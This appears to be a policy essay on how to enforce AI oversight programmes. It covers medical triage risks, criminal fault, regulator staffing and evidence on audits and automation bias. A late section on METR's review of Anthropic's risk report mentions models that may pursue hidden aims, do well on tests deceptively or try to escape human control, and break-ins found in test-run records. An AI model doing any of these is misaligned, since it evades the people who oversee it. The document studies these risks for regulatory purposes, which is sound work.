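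Whether the exemption for testing applies therefore depends heavily on how the model was used. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the breach. The exemption looks weak if OpenAI staff in Europe were using that model for everyday work, but strong if the model existed only in experiments in California. The Commission also says that duties for the most powerful models apply throughout a model's life, from the start of its main training run. This helps once a model falls under the Act, but it does not settle when a model first does so.

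The clearest remedy is an amendment covering internal use and any test from which an agent could reach outside systems. California's SB 53 already does part of this by requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use. A broad amendment would burden university laboratories and might discourage tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. Legislators could reduce these problems by limiting the duty to very capable models and requiring mainly secure containment and monitoring.

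### Proving a danger that comes and goes

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so an investigator who repeats a patient's question may get good advice. Suppose the triage system wrongly reassures a patient with certain symptoms 5% of the time. If the investigator asks ten times, there is a 60% chance of seeing no dangerous answer. The investigator would have to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

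The company may also have replaced the model since the patient used it. A duty to keep logs and old versions would let an expert test the version the patient used, and storage costs are modest. Privacy is a greater concern, because a triage service's logs contain millions of people's symptoms. A retention limit of six months or a year would reduce that risk, but some investigations would start too late.

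Design B requires a link between the danger and the missing programme, and that link depends on how soon reviewers would have noticed the problem. If each user asks one question a month, the earlier estimate of 10,000 dangerous reassurances a year amounts to one in 24,000 answers. Reviewers who read 3,000 random answers a week would find one about every eight weeks. Their chance of having seen at least one would be about 12% after the first week and 96% after six months. They would find the problem much sooner if they concentrated on questions about chest pain.

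Statistics like these may not satisfy a criminal court. In the *Franzese* judgment of 2002, which concerned a doctor's failure to treat a patient properly, Italy's highest criminal court held that statistical probability alone does not prove that an omission caused a death. The judge must be able to conclude from the evidence in the case, with a high degree of rational certainty, that it did. An Italian court might apply similar reasoning to an omission that causes danger.

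One remedy is to require proof only that a proper programme would have substantially reduced the danger. A jury could decide this from the review figures, but it might convict some managers whose omission made no difference to the patient in the case. Design A requires no such proof, but it also applies to operators whose systems are safe.

### Fault in a large company

In a large company, one team may know that the model misses heart attacks, another that nobody reads complaints, and a third that the monitoring budget is gone, so no one person knows enough to be reckless. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about a bank that had failed to report large cash transactions, an American appeals court allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to find intent by combining the knowledge of several people who were each innocently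 unaware of what the others knew.

Australia's federal Criminal Code has a more suitable rule. A court may find a company negligent by looking at its conduct as a whole, even if no individual employee was negligent, and inadequate management or supervision can be evidence of that negligence. The rule would fit the triage company, whose fault was the lack of supervision, but it would not help a prosecutor convict a manager.

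The law could require the company to name a senior person responsible for each high-impact system, as British banks have had to do for their main functions since 2016, so that a prosecutor would know whose decisions to examine. The company might appoint someone junior to take the blame, so the law would also have to require that the person controls a budget and can stop the system. Good candidates may refuse the job or demand more pay for the risk.

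### How far a reversed burden helps

Even if the company has to prove that its precautions were adequate, prosecutors must still prove what the system did and that this caused the harm. Suppose that, in cases where the company was at fault, prosecutors can prove the system's conduct 80% of the time, causation 50% of the time and poor precautions 40% of the time. If these are independent, they win 16% of the cases. If the company has to prove its precautions and fails 90% of the time, they win 36%. That is more than twice as many, but prosecutors still can't prove causation in half of all cases.

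The presumption of innocence allows some reversal of the burden of proof. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights accepted presumptions against a defendant within reasonable limits, which depend on what is at stake and whether he can still defend himself. Canada's Supreme Court upheld a reversed burden for regulatory offences in 1991, and British judges have done so for workplace safety. In the United States, under *Patterson v. New York* (1977), a legislature can require the defendant to prove a defence, but not to disprove an element of the crime. A statute like Slabe's would probably pass that test if it made reasonable precautions a true defence.

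These limits leave more room to fine a company than to imprison its managers. The company holds the records and loses only money, whereas a manager may have left and lost access to the evidence that would clear him. Under a full reversal of the burden of proof, a jury could also convict despite its doubts, as the judges conceded in *Davies*.

A lighter version would require the company only to produce some evidence of its precautions, which the prosecution would then have to disprove. This seems the best rule for individuals. It would make the company disclose its account of its safety work, and no one would go to prison while there was reasonable doubt about their guilt. Prosecutors would need experts to test that account, especially where it consists mainly of well-written policies. Neither version answers the vagueness objection, since a defendant cannot prove that its precautions were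 reasonable unless it has some idea of what the court expects.

### Too few inspectors

The European AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units responsible for compliance and for the risks of the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. These staff also write guidance and advise national authorities. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Office has well over 100 responsibilities.

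The EU AI Office's projected staff and budget are inadequate, according to a report by the think tank Pour Demain cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The report recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. At an assumed €150,000 each, they would cost €24 million a year. That is small compared with the turnover of the companies the Office supervises, but it also has to persuade specialists to accept far less than those companies pay. Lawfare adds that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

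The Office can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). But Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin warned Soares that a provider may answer that it has shut the model down and now uses another one. If an investigation takes 19 months, as the Temu case did, the provider could have replaced the model several times before it ends.

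National authorities are responsible for most other AI systems, including most medical ones. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says that effective enforcement depends on member states designating these authorities properly and giving them enough resources. An authority in a small country might have only a few people who can test a medical model.

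Companies could pay for their own supervision. The largest platforms already do so under the Digital Services Act, through a fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. At that maximum rate, a company with a net income of €1 billion would pay €500,000 and an AI company that makes a loss would pay nothing, so a charge based on turnover would work better. Fees also lead to litigation. In 2025 an EU court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method for calculating the fees in the wrong kind of legal act.

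### State and federal law in the United States

States have passed most of the AI safety laws in the US, and the federal government has tried to restrict them. In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

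An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. One argument in the order, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sold in the state even though farmers elsewhere raise nearly all of it.

Litigation can affect a law before any judgment. On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a narrower version of the state's AI law after litigation in federal court, according to Faegre Drinker. The litigation may not have been the main reason for the change, since Colorado had already postponed the original version. But a state attorney general with a small budget will hesitate to bring a first case that might turn into a long constitutional dispute with the federal government.

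Federal authorities have been using older powers in the meantime. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. The consumer-protection law the commission enforces forbids unfair and deceptive practices but does not expressly require an oversight programme.

Congress could end the uncertainty by setting national duties. Two days after those demands, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would override some state laws. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording of the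 override was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

A federal law's wording matters because the law can remove state duties without replacing them. If Congress overrode every state law on AI safety but required only published reports, Illinois's audit requirement would disappear. A federal minimum that lets states demand more would avoid this, but rules would vary by state. A reasonable compromise would be for federal law to override a state duty only where it imposes an equivalent one and a federal agency has the staff to enforce it. Companies would still argue in court about what counts as equivalent.

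### A triage company based abroad

Suppose the triage company is based in Texas, has no office or assets in Europe, and gives the woman in Bari the advice that puts her in danger. The European Commission explains that the AI Act applies to foreign companies that put AI systems on the EU market. Once the high-risk duties begin, the company will also have to appoint a representative in the EU. Italian criminal law applies if any part of an offence, or its result, occurs in Italy, so a prosecutor could rely on the danger in Bari.

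The prosecutor would have trouble getting the evidence and the defendant to Italy. The logs are in Texas, and a request for American help may take many months. The extradition treaty between Italy and the United States covers only conduct that is a crime in both countries, and American law has no close equivalent of Article 437-bis. An Italian court can try a defendant in his absence if he knows about the case, but he could avoid prison by staying away from Europe.

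Regulators also have difficulty collecting fines from foreign companies, because courts generally do not enforce another country's penalties. The Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview, which had no establishment in the EU, called the decision unenforceable. The authority said it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable.

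Blocking access works better. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI, which had no office in the EU at the time, withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and brought it back about four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check. An Italian judge can also order internet providers to block a site being used to commit an offence. But a block would take the service away from all the patients who relied on it, including those who got good advice from it.

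A block would persuade the triage company to hire reviewers only if it would lose enough customers. With a turnover of €100 million and 20 million users, the company earns €5 a year from each. If 300,000 of them live in Italy, leaving the country would cost it €1.5 million in sales, while reviewers would cost about €35 million, so it would leave. If 8 million live in the EU, losing the whole market would cost it €40 million, and hiring the reviewers might be cheaper. The AI Act has a procedure for extending one country's restriction on a dangerous system to the others, but the underlying duties do not apply to this service until December 2027 at the earliest.

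## What studies and enforcement records show about required programmes

Penalising a company for lacking an oversight programme makes sense only if such programmes reduce harm. No published study appears to have compared injuries at AI companies that must run a programme with injuries at those that do not have to. The best evidence comes from pollution control and workplace safety, where legislators have for decades required firms to plan for their own risks.

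### Planning laws and toxic releases

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) analyses laws that require a firm to study its own risks, write a plan to reduce them and monitor the results. Such laws do not prescribe which equipment the firm must install or how much pollution it may release. American meat plants, for example, have to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits there and keep checking them.

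Coglianese and Lazer think this approach suits industries whose firms differ too much for one technical rule and whose results a regulator can't easily measure. AI fits the first condition well, since a triage system and a tool that sorts job applications need different safeguards. It fits the second only partly, because physicians can measure at least a triage system's errors. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that a firm's interests may differ from the public's, so the regulator still has to check that the firm takes its planning seriously.

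Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared about 31,000 factories in American states with and without pollution-prevention planning laws, before and after the laws took effect. Fourteen states had adopted such laws. In Massachusetts, for instance, a factory had to look for ways to use fewer toxic chemicals and write a plan, but did not have to carry it out. Bennear found that the laws reduced toxic releases by roughly 30%, though the effect faded after about six years.

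The factories reported their own releases, and only for chemicals they used above a set amount. A factory could therefore stop reporting a chemical by using slightly less of it. In a later study, Bennear estimated that this might explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. States with planning laws may also have differed from the others in ways she could not measure.

Even with these limits, the result is encouraging for laws that required so little. But using fewer chemicals often saves a factory money, so a manager who is required to look for reductions may be glad to find them. Clinical reviewers only add to the triage company's costs, so a manager who has to write a plan for hiring them may never carry it out.

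### When the programme exists mainly on paper

California has required nearly every employer to have a written injury prevention programme since 1991. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (2012), by John Mendeloff and colleagues at the research institute RAND, tracked injury rates after inspections. When inspectors penalised an employer only for having no written programme, the fine averaged about $150 and injuries did not fall. When they looked further and penalised failures to train workers, correct hazards or investigate accidents, injuries fell by more than 20% over the next two years. Inspectors cited such failures in only about 5% of inspections.

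Inspectors did not choose workplaces at random, and some that had just had a bad year would have improved anyway. This is still probably the most relevant evidence for design A, which penalises only the lack of a programme, because it separates penalties for a missing document from penalties for neglected work.

Research on discrimination has produced similar evidence. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, examined 708 private American workplaces over three decades. Employers that made particular staff or a committee responsible for diversity had the broadest gains for women and Black people in management. Diversity training and evaluations of managers had the least effect. The employers chose these measures themselves, so those that assigned responsibility may have had better results because they cared more about diversity.

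The sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues studied a large sample of American employment-discrimination judgments from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted an employer's policies and complaint procedures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. The same could happen under a failure-to-prevent offence for AI if a judge with little technical knowledge had to decide whether a company's precautions were reasonable.

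### How many companies have an AI committee

Surveys of AI governance mostly count what companies say they have. In a 2025 report by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, 77% of about 670 respondents in 45 countries said their organisations were working on AI governance. Many respondents worked in privacy or governance, so companies with no such staff were probably underrepresented. "Working on" governance can mean anything from a staffed department to a draft policy.

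In 2025 the accountancy firm EY read the annual filings of 80 of the 100 largest American companies by revenue and found that 40% had given a board committee responsibility for AI, up from 11% a year earlier. A board committee may meet only a few times a year, and often oversees cybersecurity and the accounts too. Neither figure measures how many companies have someone on duty who can switch off a dangerous system.

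### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. They must also tell applicants about the tool. The auditor checks for unequal results by sex and race. For example, if a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

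*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early test of the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the findings and asked employers to correct mistakes. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

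The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if the tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for instance by carrying more weight than any other criterion. Two companies can therefore use the same software even though only one of them needs an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets this test, and of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. *Null Compliance* takes its title from the fact that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law or is exempt.

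The sample came largely from employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

The published audits were suspiciously favourable. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although people who work for audit firms said in interviews for a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that level. Some of these interviewees had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Withholding an audit may have been rational, because the maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while an unfavourable audit could help an applicant win a larger discrimination claim. The law led at least one employer to stop using such tools for New York jobs, but nobody knows whether it reduced discrimination.

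The New York State Comptroller later audited how the city's consumer and worker protection agency enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the audit. The agency waited for complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. It had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

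The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. According to DLA Piper, it agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money and staff under a new commissioner. The demonstrations may matter more than the extra staff, because the agency had already looked at these 32 companies and missed most of the problems.

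A law that punishes the lack of an oversight programme could fail in the same way if operators decide for themselves whether their systems are high-impact. The legislature could require an operator that claims an exemption to register the system and give its reasons. The regulator would then at least have a list of operators claiming exemption.

### Whether human supervisors catch mistakes

Many programmes depend on a person to check the AI system's recommendations. Experiments show that people often accept bad advice from a machine, a tendency called automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell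 from 82% to about 45%.

Training does not reliably stop people from following wrong AI advice. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The physicians diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. The group that received correct advice in every case scored 84.9% on average, while the group that received deliberately wrong advice in three cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

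Bauer cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. That is a share of the remaining errors, so the clinicians may still have made fewer errors overall than without it.

All three studies were exercises in which no patient could be injured. In the mammogram and language-model experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a product on sale should be. Supervisors might be more careful with real patients, but they might stop paying attention if the system is wrong only once in several thousand answers.

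In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin proposes requiring deployers to design the work around human limits, so that supervisors do not take the blame for a task nobody could perform reliably. For example, a judge could write down her own reasoning before seeing a risk score, and staff could practise on cases where the system fails.

Some experimental evidence supports asking people to think first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that do this on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI system. Participants relied less on the system's wrong suggestions when they had to decide before seeing them, or had to wait for them, than when they only received an explanation. They also disliked these designs more. A triage company that required its reviewers to read a patient's symptoms and choose a level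 of urgency before seeing the system's answer would therefore need to resist their complaints.

### A formal model of penalties and oversight

In Bauer's model, it is hard to see whether a supervisor is competent. A provider might prove competence by promising to pay a large sum if its service fails, since a provider with no real human backup could not afford to make that promise. The "penalty" in the model is this contractual payment, and the model does not include regulators' fines.

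Suppose an ambulance service would lose an amount *v* from a failure, and the provider promises to pay *L*. The ambulance service can prove only some failures. The model writes that probability as

θ = θ₀(1 − ξκ)

where θ₀ is the basic chance of proof, ξ measures how far the checker relies on the same underlying AI model as the system it checks, and κ is the share of errors that AI systems have in common. If both use the same model, they tend to miss the same errors, so θ falls.

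*L* must be at least *v*/θ for the payment to cover the loss on average. If θ₀ is 0.8 and ξκ is 0.25, θ is 0.6, and a loss of €1 million requires a promise of about €1.67 million. Courts may refuse to enforce more than a multiple *m* of the loss, and the provider cannot pay more than its capital and insurance allow. If a court enforces only the actual loss, *m* is 1, which is too low whenever some failures go unproved.

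English courts may enforce a larger sum if it protects a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that they would count human backup as such an interest, but only where the clause is large enough to show that the backup is real. Each case needs a minimum multiple of 1/θ. If *F*(*m*) is the share of cases for which *m* is high enough, and λ is the largest extra multiple that courts will allow, the multiple that people expect changes according to

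*D*(*m*) = 1 + λ*F*(*m*)

An expectation is stable if *D*(*m*) equals *m* and small departures from it correct themselves. With λ set at 3 for England, there are two stable outcomes. If everyone expects courts to enforce only the actual loss, *m* stays at 1, because no clause is large enough to be evidence of an interest that courts should protect. If everyone expects courts to enforce four times the loss, every clause is large enough and *m* stays at 4. The tipping point is 1.77. If insurers withdraw for long enough and providers can't pay 1.77 times the loss without them, expectations fall to 1 and generally stay there after insurance returns.

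A computer has checked the core of the proof, but the assumptions are much less certain. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised this interest. He chose the model's values from legal sources and earlier work instead of estimating them from market data. He also accepts that companies can limit the damage by drafting the contract differently. Even an effective clause would compensate the ambulance service first, because the patient is not a party to the contract.

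The simple formula for θ is the more useful result for legislators. If an operator checks its AI system with another copy of the same model, the chance of finding a failure falls, so any penalty that depends on proof has to be larger to have the same effect. A law could reasonably refuse to count such a copy as independent review.

### METR tests Anthropic's programme

Anthropic already has a large safety programme, and METR, an outside organisation, has examined parts of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the danger that the company's models might pursue harmful aims of their own. The company concluded that this risk was low, based on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

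Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

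An inspector with a checklist would have approved this programme because Anthropic had a written assessment, monitoring and an outside reviewer. METR's staff found the weaknesses by checking whether the evidence supported the conclusion. But Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, although it removed nothing.

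METR had wider access for a second project, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic this time removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

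Preparing to give an outsider access to its records also led Anthropic to a break-in that its own search had missed. The company had found its first three break-ins by scanning about 141,000 records of test runs. In August, while collecting records to give METR, staff found more tests that had been connected to the internet, including one with a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

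Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can audit such programmes properly yet. She points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that a model may have learned to do well on the tests. Her objection is strong for the most advanced models, because a law requiring auditors to certify them as safe would mostly produce confident opinions. The triage service is easier to audit because doctors already know how to recognise a missed heart attack.

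### What a law could test instead

If the law penalises only the absence of a programme, the cheapest way to comply is to buy documents. Suppose a consultant charges the triage company €50,000 for a risk policy, a list of responsible managers and a set of blank review forms. Full clinical review would cost about €35 million a year. If inspectors check only whether a programme exists, the documents remove the risk of a €3 million fine without making patients any safer.

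If the regulator tested the programme, the documents would be useless as a defence. The regulator also needs the power to suspend the service until the programme passes, because the fine is much smaller than the cost of review. Unlike a single fine, a suspension costs the company more the longer it delays.

Inspectors could test the power to stop a system by arriving unannounced at night and timing how long the person on duty takes to switch a test copy of the service to a safe mode. They should also ask what happened the last time someone wanted to stop the real one, because employees are unlikely to use that power if the last person who did was demoted.

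Staffing is harder to judge from headcount alone, since fifty tired reviewers may catch fewer mistakes than ten alert ones. Inspectors could add known mistakes to the reviewers' queue, as airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If reviewers caught 20 of 50 planted mistakes, their true detection rate would probably be between about 26% and 54%, which is imprecise but enough to show that a company claiming 95% is wrong. Such tests would measure some of the alertness that Bauer thinks a regulator can't observe. Companies might train reviewers to recognise the planted cases, so inspectors would have to keep writing new ones.

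Records of changed decisions can show whether management listens. A working programme should produce some delayed launches, corrected answers and withdrawn features. In one small example, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of an earlier risk report after METR reviewed it. A regulator should not set a quota for such changes, because a company could meet it with trivial corrections. If a log shows no changes at all, the system may be excellent or the reviewers may approve everything. Comparing the log with an independent sample of answers would usually show which is true.

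Companies will keep honest records only if those records do not become the main evidence against them. Htin proposes that deployers report major failures, and possibly near misses, to a central database. The US aviation regulator encourages similar reporting by generally waiving penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential system within ten days, as long as it involved no crime or accident. An AI law could similarly reduce fines for faults that a company finds, reports and fixes, while preserving an injured patient's right to compensation.

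Outside auditors need independence as well as access. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as just within the limit. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and a second team checked their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then polluted less.

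The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it does not show which change mattered most. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI system. But the arrangement would be simple to copy for services like triage, where tests already exist. Operators would pay into a fund, and the regulator would choose the auditor.
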